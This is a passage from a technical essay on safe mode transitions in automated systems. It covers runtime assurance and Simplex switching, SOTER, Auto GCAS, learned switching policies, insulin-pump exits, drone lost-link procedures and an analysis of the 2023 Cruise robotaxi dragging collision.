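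A persistence rule that requires three positives in a row makes false triggers much rarer. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false positives is 0.01³, or one in a million, which gives about 0.04 false triggers an hour, or roughly one a day. The third positive comes 0.2 seconds after the first, which is a small delay for a pavement robot, but the detection ranges in UN Regulation No. 157 leave only about half a second for everything except braking.

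But errors in successive checks are rarely independent. Glare that lasts two seconds can produce 20 false positives in a row, and the rule would not prevent the resulting false trigger. Even moderate correlation can greatly increase the number of false triggers. Suppose the overall false positive rate is still 1%, but half of all false positives are immediately followed by another. The 360 false positives an hour then form about 180 runs. A quarter of those runs last for three checks or more, which produces 45 false triggers an hour, more than 1,000 times the figure for independent errors.

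The added delay can also exceed 0.2 seconds, because a single missed reading restarts the count. If the monitor detects a real hazard in only 70% of checks, it needs an average of 6.4 checks to get three positives in a row, compared with 1.4 to get one, so the rule adds half a second on average.

Engineers can test for independence by recording the monitor's output during safe operation and measuring how long runs of false positives last. If most last less than half a second, a slightly longer persistence time will remove them, provided the time budget allows it. If they last several seconds, a different type of sensor is likely to help more. Abraham and colleagues instead propose a hysteresis band to filter noise in their drone's uncertainty score.

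### What frequent exits do to users

The harm from a false transition includes its effect on people who live with the system for months. Some of the best evidence comes from diabetes care. A hybrid closed-loop insulin pump uses a glucose sensor to adjust background insulin automatically, but the user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal. Medtronic calls this Auto Mode in its MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system. When the pump leaves Auto Mode, the user has to take over these adjustments.

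In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, a three-month trial with 105 children aged 7 to 13, the pump exited automatic mode 5.8 times a week per child. The most common reasons were prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check and a missed calibration, for which the user has to supply a blood glucose reading. Many of these exits may have been warranted, since a pump shouldn't rely on a faulty sensor, but a warranted exit at night still wakes the family. About 97% of the children who completed the trial continued with the system, although the trial required their parents' involvement.

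Users in ordinary care were less patient. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode after three months and 33% after a year. Of the 26 who had stopped, 16 gave sensor issues as a reason, and only three mentioned fear of low blood sugar. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports another study, in which 30% of children and young adults stopped using the whole system within six months.

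None of these studies assigned people to have more or fewer exits, so they can't separate the effect of exits from that of alarms, calibrations and faulty sensors. The review *Closed-loop systems* lists alarms, calibrations and faulty sensors among the main reasons for stopping, but not exits. Some users also cope better than others. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 within three months, and the children kept Auto Mode on for more than 85% of the time all year. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests that exit data from the first one to three months could help identify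 people who are struggling.

Medtronic designed the next generation partly to reduce exits. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) tested it with 157 adolescents and adults. They recorded 1.2 exits a week, and participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users, reports only 0.4 exits a week started by the pump and another 0.5 started by users.

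The new algorithm can give extra insulin every five minutes to correct high glucose, instead of adjusting only the background supply. This probably removed a major cause of exits, because high glucose is no longer among the three most common reasons for them that Carlson and colleagues list. The first is now the user switching automatic mode off, and the other two are a missing calibration and an expired sensor. Exits fell without an increase in time spent with low glucose, which dropped from 3.3% to 2.3%. Nobody had a severe low during the study phase, but 157 people over three months are too few to rule out a rare harm.

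## Switching to a verified backup controller

A drone about to hit a building needs a backup controller that can take over within a fraction of a second, whereas the user of an insulin pump usually has time to take over when the pump leaves automatic mode.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

The *Simplex architecture* pairs a verified backup controller with an unverified one that normally operates the machine and may be fast, efficient or learned from data. A decision module checks the machine's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. The safety proof needs to cover only the backup controller and the decision module. Later papers usually cite Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* for the idea.

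*Runtime assurance* is the broader term for monitoring an unverified component during operation and overriding it when necessary. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes this approach for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means.

Some forms of runtime assurance don't switch controllers. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible, and a blending design mixes the commands of both controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a filter can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, and that two blended controllers can cancel each other out. Switching avoids mixed commands, but the decision module has to trigger the switch at the right moment.

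### Switching while recovery is still possible

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, so if the backup controller takes over 6 m from the wall, it can't prevent a crash. By then the vehicle has left the recoverable set, which here contains every combination of distance *d* and speed *v* for which *d* is at least *v*²/10.

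Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define a recoverable set as a set of safe states in which every step by the backup controller keeps the system in the set. The backup controller can therefore keep the system safe indefinitely from any of these states. They prove that a system that starts in the set stays safe if the decision module lets the unverified controller act only when its next step would also keep the system in the set.

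A common alternative is to predict whether the unverified controller will reach an unsafe state within a short time. Miller and colleagues show that this can fail, using an example in which the unverified controller moves the system to a state that is still safe but from which both controllers lead to a crash. Predicting further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general. In the wall example, predicting 0.92 seconds ahead triggers the switch just over 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, it triggers the switch about 19 m from the wall, but the vehicle needs 40 m to stop.

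The decision module must also allow for its own delay. Suppose it checks the state every 0.1 seconds and the backup controller takes up to another 0.1 seconds to act. In the worst case, the unverified controller accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout those 0.2 seconds. The vehicle covers

10 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 2.04 m

and reaches 10.4 m/s, from which it needs 10.4²/10 = 10.82 m to stop. It must therefore switch at about 12.9 m. The table shows what happens if the vehicle crosses each threshold immediately after a check.

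| Switching rule | Threshold | Worst-case speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the wall is possible within 0.2 s | 2.0 m | 10.4 m/s |
| Only the braking distance remains | 10.0 m | 5.3 m/s |
| The vehicle could leave the recoverable set within 0.1 s | 11.4 m | 3.8 m/s |
| The vehicle could leave the recoverable set within 0.2 s | 12.9 m | 0 m/s |

The last rule is cautious. If the vehicle was travelling at a steady speed and the brakes act immediately, it stops 2.9 m short of the wall. The rule can also prevent safe manoeuvres. An unverified controller might be able to steer around the wall, but the decision module hands over to a backup controller that can only brake.

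### SOTER's rules for switching away and back

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework for robots that generates the decision module automatically. It checks the state once per period and follows two rules:

- While the unverified controller is in charge, switch to the backup controller if any possible commands could take the system out of the safe set within two periods.
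- While the backup controller is in charge, hand control back only if the system is in a smaller set of states, from which no possible commands could take it out of the safe set within two periods.

The first rule looks two periods ahead because the system may deteriorate immediately after a check, and the backup controller may need another period to act. Checking less often therefore requires more room. If the period in the wall example were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the vehicle would have to switch at 25.4 m.

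The second rule lets designers choose how strict the smaller set is. In experiments with a drone's flight controller, Desai and colleagues included every state that passed the two-period check. In the wall example, this choice would return control almost immediately. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the vehicle is travelling at 9.5 m/s, 11.88 m from the wall, and the threshold at that speed is 11.74 m. The unverified controller could take over, accelerate and trigger another switch 0.1 seconds later. If the return check instead covered the next half second, the backup controller would slow the vehicle to 3.6 m/s before handing back control about 4 m from the wall. This gap between the two thresholds is a form of hysteresis.

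Their battery monitor has a much wider gap between the thresholds for taking control and returning it. It lands the drone when two periods of maximum consumption might leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height. It returns control only when the charge exceeds 85%.

Desai and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set under these assumptions:

- Both controllers run at least once per period and control the same outputs.
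- The backup controller can keep the system in the safe set indefinitely from every state in that set.
- The smaller set satisfies the two-period condition.
- The system starts in a safe state with the backup controller in charge, or in a state from which the unverified controller can't leave the safe set within one period.
- The designers know the full range of commands that the unverified controller could issue.
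- The state estimates are accurate within known bounds.

They also require that the backup controller eventually brings the system into the smaller set. The safety proof doesn't need this condition, but without it control might never return. For example, a vehicle that stopped 5 cm from the wall would fail even the two-period check, so its backup controller would have to reverse the vehicle.

The second assumption means that the safe set must be recoverable. "Not touching the wall" doesn't qualify, because the vehicle could be a metre away and moving at full speed. Desai and colleagues' battery example doesn't strictly qualify either, because they define any charge above zero as safe, and a drone high in the air with 1% charge may be unable to land. Their switching rule avoids the problem by reserving enough charge to land.

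On a test course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the unverified controller, which could cause collisions, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with only the backup controller. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 km, the unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, and the backup controllers prevented 109 potential failures. But the drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer hadn't run the backup controller in time, which violated the first assumption. The researchers expect a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when programs run, to prevent such crashes, but they didn't test one.

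### Auto GCAS: a backup controller for a human pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same principle to fighter aircraft. The US Air Force began using it on its F-16s in 2014. The pilot takes the place of the unverified controller, and the backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at about 5 g.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if this manoeuvre began immediately, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. As in the wall example, the trigger depends on whether the aircraft can still recover.

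The designers ranked three requirements, from highest priority to lowest: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and many would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene. The pilot can override the manoeuvre, and regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

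The US Air Force and NASA tested the system on an F-16 before it entered service. It has since been credited with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. Such cases are strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system failed to act or interrupted a pilot unnecessarily.

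### Learned switching policies

The recoverable set of a complex machine can be difficult to calculate, so some researchers let software learn when to switch. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained such a policy for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay within a box-shaped area. Its backup controller turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the switch was irreversible. The policy received a penalty of 1 for leaving the area and an adjustable penalty *α* for opening the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside, it would be worth opening when the probability of otherwise leaving the area exceeded *α*.

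Training was difficult because reinforcement learning normally requires trying random actions. Even a 1% chance of opening the parachute at each step would end more than 99% of 500-step flights early, so few training flights would complete the mission. The researchers first trained the policy on flights controlled by a simple rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary.

In winds that pushed the unprotected drone out of the area about a quarter of the time, the learned policy consistently achieved a better trade-off between safety and parachute use than the distance rule. The researchers plot the results as curves but don't state the size of the improvement. The advantage makes sense because the policy also uses speed and wind, whereas the distance rule responds the same way whether the drone is flying towards the boundary or away from it.

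Miller and colleagues instead reward the policy for each step in which the unverified controller is in charge, and impose a very large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The *discount factor* *γ*, which is slightly below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With a maximum reward of *r* per step, the total reward can't exceed *r*/(1 − *γ*). For a system with *n* possible states, they set the penalty at

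*r* / (*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*))

so that it outweighs all possible rewards even after discounting. In their experiments, they replace *n* with the maximum number of steps. With 400 steps, a discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of 1, the penalty is about 1,485.

They compared their policy with one that calculates every state the system could reach in the near future. The table shows the average share of time each policy left the unverified controller in charge, over 100 trials per scenario.

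| Scenario | Learned policy | Reachability policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following a turning vehicle past an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither policy caused a safety violation in these trials, but the learned policy was much faster. In one test of the formation scenario, it took 6 milliseconds per decision. The reachability calculation took 876 milliseconds, which would use most of a one-second time budget.

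However, more time with the unverified controller doesn't always mean better performance. When the researchers rewarded the cruise-control policy for staying close to its target position instead, it used the unverified controller only 5.6% of the time but followed the vehicle ahead slightly more closely, at an average distance of 11.6 rather than 12.3.

The mathematical guarantee applies to a policy that earns the highest possible reward, but training may not find one. The reachability policy's better results in two scenarios suggest that training did not find one here. Miller and colleagues trained several versions and selected the best of those that were safe in tests. A hundred trials without a violation are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

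A learned policy can also weaken the main advantage of Simplex by making the decision module hard to verify. Lazarus and colleagues avoided neural networks for this reason and used a weighted sum of nine measurements. Miller and colleagues used networks with more than 500,000 parameters. A designer could let such a network request an early switch and use a simpler, verified check of the recoverable set to force the switch if the network waits too long.

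### Several backup controllers

A single backup controller may be too cautious in some situations and too weak in others. Jäger and colleagues let a pavement robot, which must stay within 1 m of its path, choose between two backup controllers. The slower one can recover from a wider range of positions and directions, but the faster one usually returns the robot to its path sooner.

Before deployment, the researchers calculate the states from which each backup controller can recover, for different ranges of path curvature. During operation, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the results for that curvature. The unverified controller may continue as long as at least one backup controller could recover from the predicted next state. During a recovery, the robot can switch to the faster backup controller once that controller could recover from the predicted state. The robot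 returns to the unverified controller when it is close enough to the path and closely enough aligned with its direction.

In simulations that matched the mathematical model, the robot never deviated by more than 0.98 m in 4,000 runs with an injected steering fault. Using both backup controllers gave only a small gain, letting the unverified controller continue until the average deviation was 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 m for the slower backup controller alone and 0.39 m for the faster one.

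The results were worse when the robot's behaviour differed from the model. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, predicting one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead allowed deviations of up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, the maximum was 11.4 m. Predicting ten steps ahead kept each backup controller within the limit on its own, but the combination exceeded it three times, by up to 11 cm. These violations occurred when the robot switched directly to the faster backup controller during a recovery. Only predicting 15 steps ahead kept every configuration within the limit, with a maximum deviation of 0.68 m.

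In another test, a neural network trained on human demonstrations drove the robot. In three runs on an urban track with a 12-step prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path and, apart from the start and finish, needed an average of one brief intervention per run. Checking which backup controllers were suitable took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, well within the 50-millisecond control step.

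### Certified recovery near performance limits

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) addresses machines that perform best near their physical limits, such as racing cars and fast drones. The method certifies only the backup controller. Engineers calculate a "tube" of states around a recovery path. Inside the tube, the backup controller reduces the distance to the path at a guaranteed rate. The unverified controller can do anything that keeps the machine inside the tube.

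The tube also has a known tolerance for disturbances. If its radius is *r* and the backup controller reduces the distance at a rate *γ* (a different quantity from the discount factor), then at the edge the controller reduces the distance by at least *γr* per second, and a disturbance that increases it by no more than this can't push the machine out. An optimization determines when to switch, but every permitted time is safe, so a poor choice affects only performance.

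The researchers simulated a quadrotor drone flying past an obstacle without giving its controllers the obstacle's exact size. The unverified controller used an assumed radius of 0.30 m, although the obstacle extended between 0.66 and 0.80 m from its centre along its main axes. The backup controller used an assumed radius of 0.80 m.

| Method | Successful flights | Average time | Clearance from the obstacle |
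|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety filter | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Filter using the backup controller | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 0.23 m |
| Switching within the certified tube | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 0.15 m |

The standard filter failed because the researchers gave it the wrong obstacle size, so its result doesn't show that such filters are generally unsafe. In the fairer comparison between the other two methods, switching reduced the average flight time by 22.5%, but the drone flew closer to the obstacle.

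The certificate was also quite restrictive. The tube allowed the drone to deviate at most 8 cm from the recovery path, and at the guaranteed recovery rate of 0.14 per second, the distance halves only every five seconds. The drone never left the tube, even though some gusts exceeded the limit assumed in the proof. The researchers also report that their method repeatedly recovered a full-size racing car from an aggressive line in the rain. The method covers only one switch, and handing control back would require a separate certified condition.

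### Where the guarantees fail

A proof about the backup controller applies to the real machine only if the model is accurate. If the road in the wall example is wet and allows braking at only 3 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 12.9 m away hits the wall at almost 5 m/s. Jäger and colleagues compensated for their simplified model by predicting further ahead until the tests succeeded. This is reasonable engineering, but it doesn't prove the robot will be safe on a different surface. They suggest including wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits in the original calculations.

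Wrong state estimates cause similar problems. A vehicle travelling at 11 m/s that measures its speed as 10 m/s will switch at 12.9 m when it should switch at 15.2 m. A decision module can allow for known errors by checking every state consistent with the measurements, but errors larger than expected remain dangerous. The context can also be wrong. Jäger and colleagues average the path's curvature over many points to reduce noise, but this can hide a sharp bend and make a backup controller seem suitable when it isn't. A backup controller that uses the same faulty position estimate may also steer the wrong way, even if the switch is correctly timed.

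Sometimes no safe backup action exists. Braking before the wall may cause a collision if another vehicle is following closely. A parachute stops a drone from flying away, but the drone can still drift in the wind and land on people. The simulation by Lazarus and colleagues may not represent this drift accurately, because its simplified parachute produced only vertical drag. When no backup action is safe, the designer has to find another one or restrict where the system operates, because changing the threshold isn't enough.

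## Permitted actions during the change and the state it must reach

Even if the switch is well timed, the system needs safe actions it can take during the transition. It has lost part of its ability or authority but may still be moving among people. The rules for normal operation assume ability or authority it no longer has, and the rules for a parked machine don't yet apply, so the specification needs a separate list of permitted actions for this phase.

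### What the system must, may and must not do

The delivery robot's specification permits it to finish a crossing already under way when fog arrives. If finishing is permitted but not required, a programmer could also let the robot stop in the middle of the road. The specification must therefore separate required actions from permitted ones. It must also list prohibited actions, because the route planner may keep sending commands to cross the next road.

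| | From the fog trigger until the robot is parked |
|---|---|
| Must | Finish a crossing already under way, switch on its lights, send its position to the operator |
| May | Travel along the pavement at up to 0.5 m/s, wait for pedestrians to pass |
| Must not | Start a crossing, or move after touching anything until an operator has checked around and under it |

Two of these entries conflict if the robot touches something while it is halfway across a road. The list should state that the prohibition takes priority, because the robot may not be able to tell a kerb from a child's foot.

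### Four responses compared

Most transitions use one of four responses, or several in sequence.

| Response | Least risky when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | The remaining abilities cover a slower or more cautious version of the task, and stopping would expose people to traffic | The limits rest on a wrong estimate of what still works |
| Reduce the task | Only one part of the task needs the lost ability | The remaining parts depend on it in a way nobody noticed |
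| Move to a safer place | The present place is dangerous, and the system can still sense the whole route to a better one | The movement itself hurts someone |
| Stop at once | The system no longer knows what is around it, or its movement may already be causing harm | It stops somewhere dangerous |

A rough calculation can help to choose between the last two. Suppose a car has stopped in a traffic lane and help will take 30 minutes. Using invented figures, let the chance of another vehicle hitting it be 1 in 100,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in a million per minute on the shoulder. The total risk is then 30 in 100,000 if the car stays in the lane and 3 in 100,000 on the shoulder. Moving is worthwhile if the chance that the move causes equally serious harm is below the difference, 27 in 100,000, or about 1 in 3,700.

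A car with one failed camera on a quiet road might meet that limit, but a car that has just hit something that could be a person does not, because even a 1% chance that someone is lying underneath is 37 times the limit. Waiting a minute for a remote operator to look adds a risk of only about 1 in 100,000.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the investigation included a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024) combines the timelines from the two reports in *Anatomy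 of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, and she ended up in the taxi's path.

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 s | The taxi's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.8 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
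| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classes this as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the taxi is moving |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
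| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest with a tyre on her legs |

Just before the impact, the software detected only "occupied space" ahead. It treated this as a possible person and braked, which was the right response to an unidentified object. But it did not apply the same caution to its next decision, 0.05 seconds after the stop.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests this may have been a reaction to public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic. The investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors that led the car to continue: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her,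 and was wrong about its own position. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a trigger based only on faults would have missed the problem.

Koopman argues that before a vehicle moves after a collision, the position of every vulnerable road user should be unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. The taxi did not check this. It could have detected that the condition was not met without any extra sensor, because it had been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away and then lost her position. A side camera also showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

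Koopman reports that the software requested remote help, but the car began to move before anyone answered. Waiting a few seconds would have let the remote staff see the collision on video, but they would still have needed a precise question to answer. They knew that the car had hit a pedestrian, yet Cruise first classed the event as a minor collision based on their description. An answer to "Where is the person now?" would be a better condition for releasing the car than an answer to "Is it safe to continue?"

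The taxi arguably met the wording of SAE's definition of the end state, since it ended in a stable, stopped condition. An end state defined only by the vehicle's motion doesn't rule out stopping on top of a person.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped its driverless operations in the state. In November it recalled 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and Cruise then cut its workforce by 24%. The state's Public Utilities Commission opened separate proceedings, in which Cruise offered a settlement in January 2024. Much of this was a response to Cruise's omissions. Its first two reports to the federal safety regulator did not mention the dragging, and in Koopman's view the department arguably suspended the permits more because it felt misled than because of the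 collision itself. The sanctions are therefore weak evidence of what regulators thought about the pullover rule. Koopman recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even when there is pressure to clear the lane.

### Drones that lose their control link

Most large drones can't stop in the air. When the radio link to the pilot fails, the aircraft follows a *lost-link procedure* stored on board. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, says the procedure should include at least a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and preplanned points for ending the flight. The FAA later moved these instructions into its standing order for air traffic control.

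The best response to a lost link changes during the flight. Holding, or circling at a set point, gives the link time to come back, but it uses fuel and occupies airspace. Returning makes sense soon after take-off, but near the destination it would send the drone back through all the airspace it has just crossed. Landing is usually best on arrival, if the drone can use the runway's landing system without its pilot. *Flight termination*, which deliberately ends the flight, is for when recovery isn't feasible.

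*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues) describes two attempts to standardise these choices. One is DO-400, guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2023, which gives separate instructions for eight phases, from preflight to post-flight. During arrival, the drone continues to the last point a controller cleared it to, completes any standard arrival route it has already joined, flies to the start of the approach named in its flight plan, and lands.

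A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the longest interruption before a drone must treat its link as lost at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. At the speeds Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated, a drone covers 2.3 km in 30 seconds near the airport (150 knots) and almost 20 km in 240 seconds en route (160 knots). The longer wait avoids false transitions where traffic is thin.

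Air traffic controllers can't redirect a drone that has lost its control link. They can only move other aircraft, so they need to know where the drone will go. The FAA requires the lost-link procedure to be available at the controllers' positions. The drone's transponder can send code 7400 to show that the link is lost, but the code doesn't show the route. Flightradar24 reports that UK operators flying in controlled airspace typically tell the local air traffic service about the procedure before take-off.

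In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested the timing with controllers in a simulator. The controllers received the drone's route either one or four minutes after code 7400 appeared, and the drone turned off its original path two or four minutes later. When it turned after two minutes, controllers often hadn't yet entered the new route in their system. The researchers recommend supplying the route within two minutes and allowing no turn for at least four minutes after that. The first permitted action is therefore to continue on the original path for a minimum time.

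A predictable route can still be a poor choice. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 drone flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport among recorded traffic from one morning in January 2022. For drones arriving from Shreveport, to the south-east, the standard procedure led across the busy Dallas–Fort Worth airspace and directly over its main airport.

| Route from Shreveport | Median number of aircraft that came too close (within 5 nautical miles) | Within 3 nautical miles |
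|---|---|---|
| Original flight plan | 7 | 5 |
| Standard lost-link procedure | 8 | 6 |
| Detour around the busy airspace | 4 | 3 |

An aircraft counted only if it was also within 1,000 feet vertically. The recorded aircraft couldn't react to the drone, so the figures show how many aircraft a controller or pilot would have had to move, not how many near-collisions to expect. Each route had only 11 flights, and counts varied widely even within a route. Still, halving the number suggests that a national default needs local exceptions, which planners must work out before the flight.

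A drone's collision-avoidance system can override even a published route. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, writes that this system stays active after the link fails. The drone may therefore turn away from any aircraft that comes close, including a military jet sent to intercept it. ICAO's expert panel approved its remaining rule packages for remotely piloted aircraft in March 2026. The part on international operations was due to apply from 26 November 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace, but ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing it to November 2030.

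### Weakening a requirement by the least amount

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) describes a system that calculates, while it runs, how far to reduce its task. Designers write each requirement in signal temporal logic with adjustable numbers, and specify both the strictest version worth meeting (the *optimal requirement*) and the weakest acceptable one (the *minimal requirement*). The system relaxes its current requirement by the smallest amount that makes it achievable when conditions worsen, and tightens it as far as it can when they improve.

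Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. If visibility falls below 20 m, the vehicle should get within 10 m of the pipe in the next 5 seconds:

visibility < 20 ⇒ ◇[0,5] (distance to pipe < 10)

Here ◇ means "eventually". The minimal version allows 15 seconds. A second requirement is more than 100 newtons of thrust, with a minimum of 50.

The amount of weakening is the resulting change in robustness. Suppose the thrust is 110 N now and 80 N a second later. The lower reading misses the 100 N requirement by 20 N, so the robustness is −20. Lowering the requirement to 70 N raises the robustness to 10, a weakening of 30. A requirement just under 80 N would also be met, with a weakening of only just over 20. The framework uses an optimisation program to find the smallest sufficient change and the actions that satisfy the new requirement. To do this, it needs a model of how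 the vehicle and its surroundings will behave.

In principle, the framework should begin weakening a requirement when the environment could make it impossible to meet, whatever the vehicle does. Checking this continuously would take too much computing, so the framework responds only to listed events, such as a failed thruster or a drop in visibility.

Chu and Garlan tested the framework in one simulated case study, with 100 random combinations of starting conditions and failures. On average, the vehicle inspected 86.1 m of pipeline, compared with 49.6 m for an existing method with fixed responses, such as diving a set distance. The distance inspected also varied more, with a standard deviation of 36.7 m against 23.3 m, though the spread was similar relative to the averages. Cumulative robustness, measured against the minimal visibility requirement, roughly doubled.

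This is a large improvement, but the new method, unlike the old one, could adjust requirements and also planned its actions afresh for each situation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from weakening requirements. The calculation added 0.35 seconds on average to a control cycle of 0.5 seconds, which leaves little room for slower calculations. The program failed to find a solution in less than 2% of adaptation cycles.

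The researchers say that the framework isn't well suited to safety requirements that allow no compromise, such as collision avoidance. For example, the delivery robot could relax its time limit from 30 minutes to 50, but not the rule that keeps it out of traffic lanes it can't see along. Such rules belong among the prohibitions in an action list, where the optimisation program can't change them.

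### A second failure on the way

A longer transition leaves more time for something else to fail. If a system has one further failure per 1,000 hours on average, the chance of one is about 1 in 180,000 during a 20-second transition and about 1 in 1,000 during an hour of flight without a control link. The real probabilities may be much higher, because the first failure can cause the second or both can have the same cause. In the Cruise collision, losing track of the pedestrian contributed both to the wrong classification of the impact and to the decision to move.

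The specification therefore needs a substitute for each response, and each substitute should depend on fewer working parts than the one before. A car that can't complete a pullover can stop in its lane, which requires brakes but no clear route. If its brakes fail as well, it may have to rely on the parking brake. A new failure should only move the system further down this sequence. It shouldn't restart the deadline, because a series of small faults could then keep the car moving indefinitely.

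The Cruise taxi had a second trigger of this kind, wheel slip. Without the response to it, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet (30 m). But the software took two seconds from the wheel spin to enter the degraded mode, and the car took another three to stop. Koopman notes that the investigators call this response an "immediate stop" in one place and "gradually slowing to a stop" in another. A specification should give the deceleration, since a gradual stop avoids rear-end collisions but is wrong when the car's movement is causing the injury.

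Under the FAA notice, if a drone that has lost its link then deviates from its lost-link procedure or develops another problem, controllers treat it as an emergency. They can then clear a wider area, but they still can't control the aircraft.

### When no available state is safe

After its first stop, the Cruise taxi stood in a traffic lane at night with a woman trapped underneath. Staying there exposed her to traffic, and moving injured her further. When every option is dangerous, a designer can still favour the one that is easiest to correct. Here that was staying put, because the car could still move a minute later if somebody found that the way was clear, while nobody could undo the injuries from dragging her.

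A vehicle that stays in place must also carry out certain duties, above all summoning help. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did so about two minutes after the collision. The responders then asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. The end state must therefore include a way to immobilise the vehicle that its own software cannot later override.

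An aircraft can't wait in place for long. Planners choose termination points before the flight, when they can look for empty ground, because a damaged drone without a link may be unable to find any. Ending the flight at one of these points may destroy the aircraft, but the people below are more likely to be safe.

It is better to find such situations before deployment. For each part of the operational design domain, designers can ask which end state the system could reach if a trigger fired there, and which it could reach after one further failure. Where there is no answer, the system should stay out of that part or carry a human who can intervene. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. The delivery robot's planner could apply the same test to a long bridge whose pavement is too narrow to park on.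 If fog could close in before the robot reached the far side, the robot should take another route.

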